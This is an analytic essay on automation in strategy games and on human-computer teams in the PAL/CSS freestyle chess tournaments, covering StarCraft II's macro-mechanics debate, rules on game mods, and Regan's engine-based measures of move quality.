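The argument that units should only follow orders starts from the idea that a real-time strategy game is a board game played quickly. Wayward Strategy explains that competitive players expect to know what an action will lead to, and therefore what each unit can do and how it will behave. A unit that moves on its own may put itself in danger or be out of position when the player needs it. A player with a better plan can then lose because a unit did something the player didn't order, which makes the result a less reliable measure of who was better.

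Predictability also helps the opponent. Dor argues that competitive StarCraft depends on foreseeing, which means working out from a few visible signs what the other side has and what it can do next. A player who spots a Photon Cannon knows that the enemy has a Forge, the building it requires, and can guess that a new base lies behind it. Such inferences would be weaker if units followed their own inclinations. The drawback is that units that do only what they are told need someone to direct them, so a faster player gets more out of the same army, though players who admire speed consider that a virtue.

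Supporters of autonomous units object that obedient ones make poor soldiers. Wayward Strategy observes that many casual players get angry when troops ignore an obvious threat, and that players used to other kinds of game expect soldiers to act like soldiers. Autonomy also makes games easier to learn, because soldiers who take cover by themselves survive when a beginner isn't watching them. It can also give players other problems worth solving, such as managing risk and overlapping fields of fire in Company of Heroes instead of pursuing pure efficiency. The essay also suggests games in which orders pass through a chain of command, or troops lose confidence in their commander and defect.

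One of the essay's readers replied that a clever unit need not be unpredictable, as long as the player knows what it is most likely to do and can intervene. This is true of the infantry on the bridge, whose reaction any player could learn after seeing it once or twice. It is harder to maintain for a unit that responds to many circumstances at once, because the player would have to consider them all to predict what it will do. The Titan's charge was a good move against a light tank but would have been a bad one if the tank had been bait, whereas an obedient Titan would have stayed where it was in both cases.

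The essay expresses doubt that more autonomy would improve competitive games, but argues that there is much more room for it in single-player games. There, a player's troops can act unexpectedly without giving a human opponent an undeserved win, and the designer can build the whole game around soldiers who make their own decisions, as Majesty did.

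## The freestyle chess tournaments, 2005 to 2008

Unlike the matches at León, the freestyle tournaments let unaided engines, assisted amateurs and assisted grandmasters compete in the same event. ChessBase hosted eight of them between 2005 and 2008 on Playchess, its online chess server. The German magazine Computerschach & Spiele (CSS) organised them and the PAL Group, a company in Abu Dhabi, paid for the prizes, so the series became known as PAL/CSS.

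Anyone could enter from home for a fee of 10 to 25 euros, but players with international titles paid nothing. Entrants could use as many computers, databases and human helpers as they liked. In the first six events they could also leave an engine to play alone. ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008) explains that the organisers then banned automatic play because it caused too many technical problems and, in their view, went against the spirit of the contest.

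In 2005, untitled players had to qualify for the eight-round main stage, where they met the titled players. The top eight then played four-game knockout matches. From 2006 the main stage was open to everyone and drew roughly 90 to 150 entries, with the top eight or ten going on to a round-robin final. The organisers planned the seventh event as a single nine-round tournament without a final. Players usually had 60 minutes each, plus 15 seconds per move. The first event had a prize fund of $20,000, half of it for the winner. Later funds were $16,000, with a first prize of $7,000 or $8,000.

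### Two amateurs win the first event

The PAL Group was developing Hydra, a chess supercomputer with special-purpose hardware, and entered two versions in the 2005 freestyle tournament. Spectators expected both to reach the quarter-finals easily, but according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), neither did. Zor_champ, with 16 processors, played without human involvement and scored 3½ out of 8, finishing 24th of 43 starters. Ares01, with 32 processors, had some human help and came 16th with 4 points. Its team had installed that version two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

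Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The only engine playing unaided in the quarter-finals, Dieb Fritz, ran on a four-processor machine that could examine five million positions a second. It lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who played with a computer as Tank1. By move 17 of one game, two of the engine's pawns were stuck on dark squares, where they restricted its dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until the engine had only that bishop left against his knight, and won. Dieter Steinwender, the editor of CSS, annotated the game and doubted that a program could have planned so far ahead.

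On 15 June 2005, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was "the most powerful chess playing entity on the planet". The evidence was thin, because titled players entered the main stage directly, and their taking six of the eight places would be unremarkable if most of the starters had titles. It was also unclear who was behind the strongest performer so far, an entry called ZackS, which had won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main stage with 6½ out of 8, a full point clear each time. Its captain would say only that he was a 24-year-old statistician and was not working alone. Most people assumed that at least one grandmaster was helping him, and there was a rumour that it was Kasparov.

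Four days later ZackS won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had the help of computers and a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose American ratings were 1685 and 1398. Without computers, either of them would have lost practically every game to such opponents. Kasparov confirmed that he had not been involved.

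### How ZackS chose its moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three home computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and ordinary commercial engines. For each decision they listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on agreement among the engines. Each of them then investigated different lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

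The comparison was useful because they knew how the engines tended to go wrong. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess, and the pair said one of their main strengths was knowing how each program evaluated different kinds of position. They also claimed to get past the horizon effect, an engine's failure to account for anything beyond its search depth. A person can do this by playing out a promising line on the screen and starting a new search from its end. Kasparov later described the pair's skill as "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions.

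In a quarter-final, ZackS played Rentner2, the international master Jörg Blauert with a computer. At move 30 the spectators, who were all following with strong engines, agreed that ZackS would move a rook to e1. ZackS moved the other rook to g5 instead. It played the expected move three turns later, when the move was much stronger, and Blauert soon resigned.

The pair did much of their work before the games, including searching databases for statistics on openings. In the third game of the final, this preparation and the clock mattered as much as the analysis. The first two games had been draws, and Dobrov had found a good answer to their main line against the Najdorf, a popular defence for Black. They switched to a backup line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, mostly in positions where Black had replied with a pawn move to b5. To reach these positions, they chose a slightly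 different seventh move from Stephen's usual one, because they thought Dobrov, who rarely played the Najdorf, would answer it with that pawn move almost automatically.

He did, and then began to spend two or three minutes on each move, so they concluded that he had run out of prepared moves. At move 16 they played a pawn push that Stephen had found in a correspondence game, in which players have days for each move. Thanks to the 15-second bonuses, they now had two minutes more than at the start, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left. They used this lead to test which plans worked in the new position. At move 23 almost every engine ranked the pawn move h3 first. They played a queen move instead, because it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns, the only plan they thought made sense for him. He resigned at move 58, and a draw in the fourth game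 settled the match.

The method worked less well when a complicated position left no time to settle an argument. In the second game against Blauert, they spent a long time considering a pawn move without reaching a clear conclusion, then chose a poor bishop move and were probably lost soon afterwards. In the third, Blauert was in trouble and short of time, but they argued about what to play and missed the best continuation.

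### One player with one engine

Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician, won the fifth event in March 2007, playing alone under the name Flying Saucers. He was a better player than either member of ZackS, but his international rating of 2163 was still club level. His report appears in an article by Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster who represented the PAL Group, reported on the series and played in it as Ciron.

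Nickel (2007) records in *Freestyle Chess* that Nielsen used a single engine, Rybka, and ran two copies of it. One copy, on a fast four-core machine, searched only for the best line, to find resources deep in the position. The other, on his own slower computer, listed the best two, three or four moves. If the first was far better than the rest, the move was forced and he could continue. If several were close in strength, he had alternatives to check.

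ZackS looked for disagreement between engines, whereas Nielsen relied on knowing one engine's faults. He wrote that to interpret an engine's output, a player has to know which lines it neglects and which positions it misjudges. He doubted that a second or third engine would much improve the decisions of a player who could correct for these faults. In the first round of the preliminary stage, he reached a position that looked like a certain draw. He knew that Rybka and most other engines judged pawn endings badly many moves in advance, so he looked for one and found a winning line that began with a rook check. His opponent chose the wrong way to force the draw, and Nielsen won.

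Like ZackS, he prepared openings in which an opponent's engine would be little help. In the first round of the final he gave up a rook for a bishop with a move he had worked out at home and believed no engine would find. His opponents at first wondered whether he had slipped with the mouse. Soon afterwards they spent twenty minutes on one reply, which left them with about 25 minutes while he still had an hour. Seven rounds later he beat ZackS, which had pushed a pawn towards his king, a kind of attack that Rybka tended to overrate.

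Xakru, the Czech pair who won the fourth event, did no special opening preparation for the final. According to *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006), they lived about 250 kilometres apart, talked over Skype and ran different engines on up to four computers. Jiri Dufek supplied ideas that the engines overlooked, while Roman Chytilek deliberately opposed the engines and kept the position as confusing as possible. Nielsen, who came prepared, finished second.

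### The eight winners

| Event | Winner | Who was behind the entry | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. May–June 2005 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs | Humans |
| 2. March–April 2006 | Zor_champ | The owner of the PAL Group, with Hydra | Mainly the machine |
| 3. June–July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of Rybka, Iweta Radziewicz and the grandmaster Michal Krasenkow | Humans |
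| 4. September–October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, correspondence players | Humans |
| 5. March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, club player | Human |
| 6. June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich (formerly Radziewicz) | Humans |
| 7. September 2007 | Anson Williams | English engineer without a chess rating | Human |
| 8. April 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, Italian correspondence player | Human |

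The evidence for the last two tournaments is less detailed. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists Williams as the seventh champion, and the Wikipedia article *Eros Riccio* lists Riccio as the eighth. ChessBase reported that insiders believed Ultima, the tenth and last qualifier for the eighth final, was Riccio. Players in both tournaments had to enter moves by hand, though a player could still have copied an engine's first choice every time.

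Some later papers state that centaurs always came first, but whether that is true depends on how one counts Zor_champ. In 2005 Hydra had played under that name with no human. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, calls the 2006 winner a team but says that Hydra drove it, and uses the word "centaur" only for its last-round opponent, which was his own entry. In a report on the third event, Nickel lists Zorchamp "with Hydra" separately from three stand-alone Rybka engines, which suggests that a person took some part. He does not describe any decisions this person made, so the human contribution to the second title is unknown, and Zor_champ is best classed as mainly a machine.

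The short time control at that event, 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, also suited machines. Four of the eight finalists were unaided engines, and one of them, Rybka, came third. The organisers returned to the longer time control for the next event so that people could play a more constructive part. The advantage of owning Hydra was also brief. Zor_champ finished last in the final of the fourth event, half a year after its victory.

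The sixth event produced the other apparent exception. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Mission Control, an unaided Rybka on 32 processors entered by Sujay Jagannathan, won the main stage with 6½ out of 8. The main stage was only the qualifying round, and in the final, three weeks later, Mission Control scored 4 out of 9 and came sixth, two points behind the Rajlichs. No unaided engine is known to have won a whole PAL/CSS event, though one did win a freestyle tournament in 2017.

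Main-stage results still show how well engines could do alone. About half the entrants in the sixth event let their engines play automatically, and so did five of the ten qualifiers, the share one would expect if human help made no difference. Nielsen estimated that unaided engines made up 30 to 50% of the field in the fourth event, but only two of the ten finalists. Neither comparison is a fair test of human help, because entrants chose whether to play automatically, and owners of powerful machines had less reason to intervene in the games.

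Centaurs did better in the finals, which Nickel attributes to their knowing whom they would meet and being able to prepare. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, analyses how Flyingfatman, a team led by the English computer specialist Nick Carlin, beat Mission Control in the first round of the final. Carlin's side steered the engine into a sharp line of the Najdorf and played a fairly new move at move 21, which was not in the engine's book of stored opening moves. The engine kept moving quickly when it needed a long search. At move 24 the centaur played a quiet bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later. The engine's search did not reach that far until it was too late, and Mission Control resigned soon after an 11-minute search at move 26.

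This game shows that a prepared person could beat a strong engine, but it was Mission Control's only loss to a centaur in that final. It drew its other five games against centaurs, including the one with the Rajlichs. Nickel counted Klosterfrau, which tied for second place, as a centaur, although its owner, the international master Dennis Breder, took part in only two of its nine games. An engine with a good opening book played the other seven. The final table therefore overstates the gap between centaurs and machines.

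### "Weak human + machine + better process"

Kasparov did not play in the 2005 tournament, but he drew the best-known lesson from it in a 2010 essay. In his view, the combination "weak human + machine + better process" did better than a powerful computer playing by itself. He found it more surprising that it also did better than a strong player who had a machine but a worse process. By process he meant how people and programs work together.

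The formula spread beyond chess. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) repeated it in a Harvard Business Review article about work, whose summary says that a really good process predicted success better than having the best players and the best program. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM mentioned the name "Kasparov's Law" and was sure that it applied to all fields of human-machine cooperation.

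The 2005 results give some support to the first part of the formula. ZackS finished far above Hydra using three home computers against 16 or 32 processors, which makes its success more impressive. However, the larger Hydra had human help and was running an untested version, so it was not a fair example of a strong computer alone. Unaided engines also did much better in later events, with Rybka finishing third in 2006 and Mission Control scoring 6½ points in 2007.

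The comparison with strong humans is harder to test. Nobody published an account of how Dobrov and his partner worked, or what computers they had. The main reason for calling their process inferior is that they lost, which makes the winner's process better by definition. Kasparov could have avoided this problem only by judging the two methods before he knew the result.

The word "weak" is also misleading. Cramton and Stephen were weak at playing chess unaided, which freestyle chess didn't require. Stephen had far more experience of engine games than most grandmasters could have had, and the decisive win came from a line he had tested for months. A grandmaster with little experience of engines was arguably the weaker player in this kind of chess. If so, the more skilled side won, and the result can be explained without a special role for process.

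The final was also short, with ZackS beating Dobrov by one win and three draws. If 60% of games are draws, it takes roughly 20 games to distinguish a lead of 100 rating points from chance, and about 80 for a lead of 50 points. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole tournament, since ZackS had scored 12½ out of 15 before the knockout matches began. Those games establish that the entry was strong, but not how much of its success came from its method, its preparation, its choice of engines or the surprise of meeting an unknown opponent. Cramton and Stephen had kept their names secret so that others would take them seriously, which also made it impossible for opponents to prepare for them.

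ZackS never won again, but its members shared third place in the fourth event under the name Elissa, and Cramton reached the last final under another name. In Nickel's rating list after six events, ZackS ranked 33rd with a rating of 2616 from 65 games, while the Rajlich team was rated 2740 from 62. At those ratings, the Rajlich team would be expected to score about 0.67 points a game against ZackS. If ZackS had a better process in 2005, others had matched or improved on it by 2007.

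The formula leaves out hardware. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, thought that the human players' positional ideas had decided that final, not their machines. He also noted how often people spoiled their own games. One finalist, Campolungo, made two mouse slips, and the first turned an equal position into a lost one. But Nielsen firmly believed that he would have had little chance in his first final, where he came second, without the faster computer that Rajlich lent him. Rajlich lent him another for the event he won.

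In their 2008 advice, the organisers gave process less credit than Kasparov did. They wrote that a weak player with a very powerful machine and a good opening book could win a prize with some luck, while a strong player with a weak computer and no experience of engines had no chance of a top place. They agreed with Kasparov that chess strength alone was not enough, and the other winners support this better than ZackS does. Williams had no chess rating and Nielsen was a club player, while none of the grandmasters in the sixth event reached the final.

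Testing the claim about process would have required long matches in which the same people used the same computers but different methods. Nobody held such matches during the series. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan later used an engine instead to compare the moves from these tournaments with those of computers playing alone.

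## The argument over automating routine work in strategy games

Blizzard announced StarCraft II in May 2007 with an interface that did much more for the player than the first game's. New workers could start mining without an individual order, a feature players call automining, and players could assign many production buildings to a single key. Good players of the original had spent years learning to do this work quickly by hand. In *Competitive play issues*, a September 2007 thread on the StarCraft fan site Team Liquid, one player asked why iloveoov, a Korean champion famous for his enormous armies, should "give up his amazing skills" so that someone who had just bought the game could compete with him at macro.

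Dustin Browder, the lead designer, explained his reasoning in GameStar's *Starcraft 2*, a pre-release interview. Sending a new worker to the minerals "does not create an interesting choice", he said, because the player wants the same thing nearly every time. Production did involve such choices, but in an early version a player could select nine hatcheries, the buildings where the insect-like Zerg race produces its units, and turn all their larvae into cheap fighters with one key. This saved clicks but led to bad armies, because it was very hard to order a mix such as five Zerglings, three Overlords and ten Roaches. Blizzard therefore made players choose a unit for each larva, just as they had to press a key for each marine.

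That still left players with much less to do in their bases. In GosuGamers' *SC2 Questions and Answers 16*, a Team Liquid member asked what new macro work would keep the economy as demanding as the fighting, and Blizzard replied that it was working on an answer. In Shacknews' *StarCraft 2 Update* in 2008, Blizzard's community manager, Kevin Yu, described one attempt, in which gas geysers ran dry and the player had to spend minerals to refill them and find other work for the gas workers in the meantime. Yu wanted players who were better at macro, and might build two or three times as many units, to be able to compete with players who were better at micro. If macro took no effort, the macro players would lose their advantage.

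### Larvae, MULEs and Chrono Boost

In February 2009 Blizzard announced a repeated task for each of the game's three races in *Q and A 49*. The Zerg task was larva injection. The player selects a queen, presses a key and clicks on a hatchery, which later produces four extra larvae. Every Zerg unit starts as a larva, so this means four more units. Professionals repeated the task roughly every 40 seconds at each hatchery. With four hatcheries and three actions for each, this took only 18 of a professional's 300 actions per minute. The hard part is remembering to do it during a battle. A queen could not inject a hatchery again until the previous larvae had appeared, so a player who returned 40 seconds late had permanently lost four larvae.

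The Terrans, the human race, got the MULE, a mining robot that works for about a minute. The player calls it down with energy that builds up over time in an upgraded command center. A Terran player who forgets can call down several MULEs at once later, so the mistake does less harm than a late injection. The same energy can also be used for a scan, which reveals part of the map and any cloaked units there. The Protoss, an advanced alien race, first had an ability that made workers carry more minerals for a short time. Blizzard later replaced it with Chrono Boost, which speeds up one building, so the player chooses whether to use it for workers, soldiers or research.

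Blizzard insisted that these abilities were not chores, and beginners could do without them. In a 2009 post preserved by StarCraft Wiki, staff member Xordiah explained that the game would not use them automatically because players could spend the energy on other things, so spending it on the economy "should still be a choice".

Experienced players who tried a test version that summer disagreed. Team Liquid's *Macromanagement in Starcraft II* (2009) estimated that a MULE brought in 187 to 300 extra minerals a minute. At 50 minerals a marine, using a scan instead meant giving up about four to six marines. The article concluded that players had only an "illusion of choice" and would always call the MULE unless cloaked units forced them to scan. That was too strong for Terran players, since professionals did scan to scout, and some lost games by calling a MULE at the wrong moment. It was closer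 to the truth for larva injection, which players skipped only in rare situations.

### The experiment of 2015

Blizzard returned to the question while testing Legacy of the Void, the last StarCraft II expansion. The expansion had more fighting in more places, so the designers looked for something to make easier. In *Community Feedback Update July 31st* (2015), they wrote that the macro tasks were difficult but that hardly anyone could see how well a player was doing them. Their main example was larva injection, which the player, the opponent and the spectators all had trouble judging. They proposed either weakening larva injection, MULEs and Chrono Boost and making injection automatic, or removing MULEs and Chrono Boost and having each automatic injection produce two larvae instead of four.

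Blizzard put the second version into the public test in August. Kotaku Australia's *Blizzard Is Removing Macro Mechanics From StarCraft 2 And Fans Are Divided* also describes a more radical version that the designers had tried internally, in which the game built units automatically. Players could not save enough to open a new base because the game kept spending their money, and play became so fast that it felt alien even to the designers. Automatic production removes a choice from the seemingly routine task of ordering marines, because sometimes the right decision is to order none.

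The abilities returned within weeks in automatic form. PCGamesN's *Legacy of the Void gets macro-mechanics back, now they're auto-cast* attributed this partly to the huge amount of rebalancing that removing them completely would have required. By September the team was split almost evenly over whether to restore the old versions. Blizzard asked whether better design was worth taking away a skill that players had practised for years, in a statement that the American professional Kevin "qxc" Riley reproduced in *qxc's thoughts*.

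The designers came to a different conclusion for each race. They brought back the manual MULE because it had never been hard to use, and because automating it had removed the choice between using energy on MULEs or on scans. For Chrono Boost, they could not find a rule for moving it between buildings that always did what the player would have wanted. For Zerg, the main concern was the players' reputation. David Kim, a senior designer, wrote in *Community Feedback Update September 18* that automatic injection would lead people to belittle great Zerg players by saying that "Zerg has no macro to do", and that the benefit did not outweigh this. Kim also denied that Blizzard had wanted an easy game, saying the aim had been to free clicks from dull tasks for parts of the game that were more exciting to watch.

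Blizzard settled on letting players queue several injections on one hatchery. A queen accumulates energy slowly, so she usually has enough for three injections only if the player has already missed some. Queueing lets that player recover the missed larvae later, but a professional who injects on time still gets them sooner. In *Legacy of the Void Beta Balance Update* (2015), dated 2 October, Blizzard also cut each injection from four larvae to three, so players lost fewer larvae by missing one. The expansion came out that November.

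### Strategy, access and empty clicks

People who wanted more automation argued that a strategy game should reward the better plan. Riley had always felt that macro was a burden on the way to the interesting parts. Kotaku Australia quotes him as writing that what mattered was "the decision of what to make, not the execution of actually making it". In a forum debate, a Supreme Commander player called Blodir proposed a stricter test: an action belongs in a game only if the player is choosing between at least two alternatives that matter, and any other action is a crude way to make the game harder. Chrono Boost passes this test, but larva injection does not.

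Some decisions in strategy games only look like choices, which makes it harder to judge what to automate. In GreenBag's *Things that annoy you in RTS games* (2013), a thread on the Planetary Annihilation forum, one player distinguished challenges of choice from challenges of calculation, in which one of the options is always best. Both can be fun, but a calculation disguised as a choice mainly traps beginners. Programs do calculations well, and automating one takes little away from an expert who already knows the answer.

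The second argument is that routine work keeps some people from taking part. "I'm too old to focus on my APM," one player wrote in the same thread. A player with arthritis or limited use of one hand may understand the game well and still be unable to issue orders in time. Riley described macro as the gateway to the rest of the game, because players must produce an army before they can use it well.

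Defenders of manual work fairly replied that StarCraft matches players of similar strength, so a slow player mostly meets opponents who also forget to inject, and neither needs to inject to enjoy the match. In *TLO on macro mechanics* in October 2015, the German professional Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, suggested that players who fall behind on production could put up more buildings than a professional would need and spend their money in fewer, larger rounds. This is somewhat less efficient but may still win them more games.

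Matchmaking only equalises results. Two slow players may each win half their games and still spend most of their time on tasks they dislike. A player with excellent judgement whose disability slows their play will be matched with faster opponents who have worse judgement, and can't find out how good their plans are against people who plan equally well. Automating routine tasks would give these players better games, even if they won no more often.

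### Attention as a resource

The best argument against automation is that a click can involve a decision even when its purpose is obvious. The Team Liquid writer stuchiu argued this in *The Curious Case of soO's Macro Mechanics*, published three days after Blizzard's July proposal. Because attention is limited, a Zerg player in a battle has to decide whether to look away to inject. Injecting is almost always worth doing, but it may not be worth doing at that moment. TLO gave the example of an enemy attacking a worker just as an injection is due. The player can inject and probably lose the worker, or inject late to try to save the worker and risk losing it anyway.

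Manual injection gives the opponent something to attack. Terran and Protoss players raided Zerg bases partly to interrupt the rhythm of injections. A raid that killed nothing could still make the Zerg player miss an injection, which meant four fewer units a little later. Players called this indirect damage. If the program injects, a raid has to kill something to be worthwhile. Automating injections would therefore remove some of the Terran and Protoss players' options, even though their own interface stayed the same. Stuchiu expected less harassment as a result.

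Blizzard hoped that Zerg players with spare attention would attack more. TLO expected the opposite. If both players could watch their armies all the time, both would always be on guard, and since defenders usually have an advantage, neither would want to start a fight. The 2015 test could not settle this, because it lasted only a few weeks and Blizzard changed many other things at the same time. The patch that removed Chrono Boost, for instance, also changed the Protoss charge attack and the speed of research.

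Manual work also separates good players from very good ones. Stuchiu's example was soO, a Korean Zerg player, against Flash, a Terran who had won 79% of his games in the preceding month. Flash had just come from behind to crush Solar, whom stuchiu considered the second-best Zerg player of the time. Against soO, Flash attacked repeatedly and lost his army each time, because soO kept injecting during the fighting and reinforcements arrived before the battles ended. The example shows what good injections make possible, but it rests on a few games, and stuchiu also credited soO with attacking at better moments. Stuchiu himself admitted that injection might decide games more heavily than one skill should.

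He also did not think that speed usually beat strategy among professionals. Of 26 leading players he listed, he thought only four had dominated through mechanics, and those four were also innovators. Cure, a Terran player with nearly the best mechanics in the world, had worse results than two slower Terrans who planned better. But all of these players were fast enough to be professionals, so we can learn little from the list about amateurs, for whom production often decides the game before strategy can.

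Both sides can appeal to the experience of spectators. Blizzard was right that few viewers notice an injection, and some fans recalled that soO had to reach two finals in a row before commentators understood how good his macro was. Stuchiu replied that novices miss subtleties in every sport and enjoy it no less. TLO thought the matches of 2010 and 2011 were exciting because the players made more mistakes, and that a game that overloads professionals leaves room for comebacks. Work that viewers don't notice can therefore make fights more enjoyable to watch, provided it is hard enough that even the best players get it wrong.

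One of TLO's readers objected that difficulty can come from depth or from mere complexity. The reader argued that if professionals make mistakes in battle only because they are busy with something dull, the designers should make battles richer instead. That is better when it works, but it is hard to do, because any new ability that is nearly always worth using becomes another chore.

### When nothing replaces the work

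In *RTS Economics and Player Agency* (2015), Brandon Casteel, an American blogger on strategy games, argued that a game which removes a core activity must add systems of at least comparable depth. His main example was Grey Goo, a 2015 real-time strategy game made partly for fans of Command & Conquer. Its players choose where to put a refinery, and the program builds and steers the harvesters. In Command & Conquer, players had to send harvesters farther away as nearby resources ran out, and could choose between a rich field near the enemy and a poor one near home. Automating the harvesters removed that choice along with the work of steering them.

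Casteel thought that this contributed to the disappointment of Command & Conquer veterans. In *The Importance of Control Over Tactical Outcomes in RTS Design* (2016), he later attributed the game's failure to catch on mainly to slow units that could not escape a losing battle, so that one bad fight often decided the match. Both explanations may be true, which shows how hard it is to blame automation for a game's reception.

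The rule explains why some simplified economies work. In Company of Heroes 2, points on the map produce most resources without workers, so players can focus on cover, retreats and damaged squads. Supreme Commander automates more than StarCraft but gives players far larger armies and economies to plan. Casteel cites both as evidence that a game can strain a player's attention without demanding fast clicking. He sees both benefits and drawbacks in the mechanical burden, since a game that rewards efficiency everywhere lets players succeed in different ways but also punishes tiny mistakes.

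Designers can also remove a choice unintentionally when they automate a task. In Offworld Trading Company, a 2016 game about business on Mars, players originally managed the routes of their freighters. According to Designer Notes, this took so much time that the game became about shipping instead of the resource market. The developers automated deliveries and added override buttons for sending goods early or supplying a particular building. But players could no longer send a freighter on a longer route to avoid pirates. The developers accepted this because the market was the part of the game they cared about.

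Master of Orion III, a turn-based game of galactic empire released in 2003, is the standard warning against automating too much. Players of the earlier games had to manage every planet, which became tedious once an empire had dozens of them. The third game gave the planets to computer governors called viceroys, and many players complained that it played itself. They could click through turn after turn while the empire grew. When they did intervene, a viceroy might change their orders, and the game often gave no clear reason.

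That complaint combines two faults. The viceroys took over decisions that players had enjoyed making, and players could not reliably take them back. An early design gave players a limited number of "imperial focus points" to spend on interventions each turn, so the main strategic problem would have been choosing which planet deserved attention. The points would have limited players' attention, much as the need to click does in StarCraft. The developers dropped the points before release but kept much of the automation around them, which left players with little to allocate.

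### What players may automate for themselves

These arguments concern help that the designers give to everyone. The objection to programs that players write themselves is simpler, because if only one side has the help, the match no longer compares the two players on equal terms. Blizzard's licence for StarCraft treats any unauthorised software that controls the game automatically as cheating. In August 2015, the game's test version injected larvae for every Zerg player, but a player who had written a script to do the same in an ordinary match would have risked a ban.

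Communities that run their own games have to draw finer distinctions. FAForever, the fan-run service for playing Supreme Commander online, allows interface modifications (mods) but has banned some that gave orders automatically, including ones that moved units or collected wreckage for resources. EcoManager, a mod that pauses buildings when energy runs low, was harder to judge. Shields fail when energy runs out, and a player busy fighting may not notice in time. A player in the debate over the mod described a match in which a streamer ordered fourteen construction stations at once, creating a deficit of 30,000 units of energy. The mod immediately paused other buildings and kept the shields up.

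In the forum thread *Ban EcoManager & Similar Mods*, a player called BlackYps argued for banning all mods that pause units automatically. Several players replied that the ban would be impossible to enforce because a mod's author could make the pauses look human. BlackYps answered that nobody abolishes speed limits because some drivers get away with speeding, and that organisers could at least check tournaments. Another player, CheeseBerry, worried less about the strength of the mod than about beginners who did not know that such help existed. He would have openly allowed automatic pausing and kept the ban on automatic movement, reclaiming and attacks.

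Blodir drew the line elsewhere, using his test of whether a player faces a real choice. A player short of energy always wants to pause mass fabricators, which turn energy into the game's other resource, so he would let a program do this if everyone had the program. He thought players should decide for themselves which construction to pause, because that depends on their plan. A player called snoog objected that balancing the economy was a large part of the game, and that automatic control would rescue people from their own mistakes.

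Jip, a developer on the project, added automatic control of fabricators to the test version of the game. When stored energy falls below 40% and the player is using more than they produce, the program switches off one fabricator per step of the simulation. It switches them back on, one at a time, when storage rises above 60% and income can support them. Casual players can therefore ignore the fabricators most of the time. Switching off a hundred takes about ten seconds, which is too slow for a sudden crisis, so experts who react by hand still have an advantage, much as they did with Blizzard's queued injections.

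Jip also answered snoog's question of why the players did not let an AI play for them. He pointed out that Supreme Commander already repeated factory orders, ran ferries and chose targets, and that everyone who objected to automatic fabricators used at least some of these features. His examples show that what players count as cheating depends partly on what they are used to.

Other communities start from more permissive rules. Beyond All Reason and Zero-K, another free game descended from Total Annihilation, let players add small interface scripts called widgets, though match hosts in Beyond All Reason can disable custom ones. Zero-K builds much of the help into the game, and its units can dodge shots and keep their distance from enemies with shorter range. One of its developers, GoogleFrog, wrote in GreenBag's thread that he disliked the idea that competitive play meant "clicking really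 fast". If everyone's units dodge, nobody needs a private script for it, and a player can still gain by overriding them at the right moment. Without such common features, open scripting favours players who can program or know where to find the best widgets, skills that most players did not come to test.

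## What the human added to freestyle teams, measured from the games

Tournament results reflect a team's computers, opponents and luck as well as its skill. After the PAL/CSS series ended, researchers looked for the human contribution in the games. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, used an engine to judge the quality of the moves. Later, three management researchers compared the same people's results in chess with and without engines to find out which abilities predicted success.

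### Three ways to score a move

For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan analysed 4,374 performances in 2013. Each performance had at least 100 moves and was normally one entrant's moves in one event. PAL/CSS entrants supplied 850 of them, and the others came from engine tournaments and matches, correspondence championships and the León events of 1998 to 2002. Regan compared the moves played with the choices of Stockfish 4, which was then brand new. The engine searched each position to a depth of 19, which rarely took more than 20 seconds. He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

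Move match is the percentage of moves that agree with the engine's first choice. Average error is how much worse the played moves were than the engine's choices, in pawns per move. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan describes a player who could have kept an advantage of +0.48 but chose a move worth −0.27, an error of 0.75.

Scaled error gives the same loss less weight when one side already stands better. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that strong players lose almost twice as much per move when they are about half a pawn ahead as when the game is level. They suggested that people perceive differences in proportion to the size of the advantage, because they thought it strange to conclude that masters play half as well with a small advantage. Their formula therefore divides each small step of a loss by one plus the size of the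 advantage at that point.

The table applies the three measures to four invented moves.

| Value of engine's choice | Value of move played | Match | Error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.48 | +0.48 (same move) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| +0.30 | +0.28 | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +0.48 | −0.27 | No | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| +2.48 | +1.73 | No | 0.75 | 0.24 |

This player has a move match of 25%, an average error of 0.38 and a scaled error of 0.22. A move that is worse by 0.02 lowers the move match as much as one that loses three quarters of a pawn.

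### A clear lead on one measure

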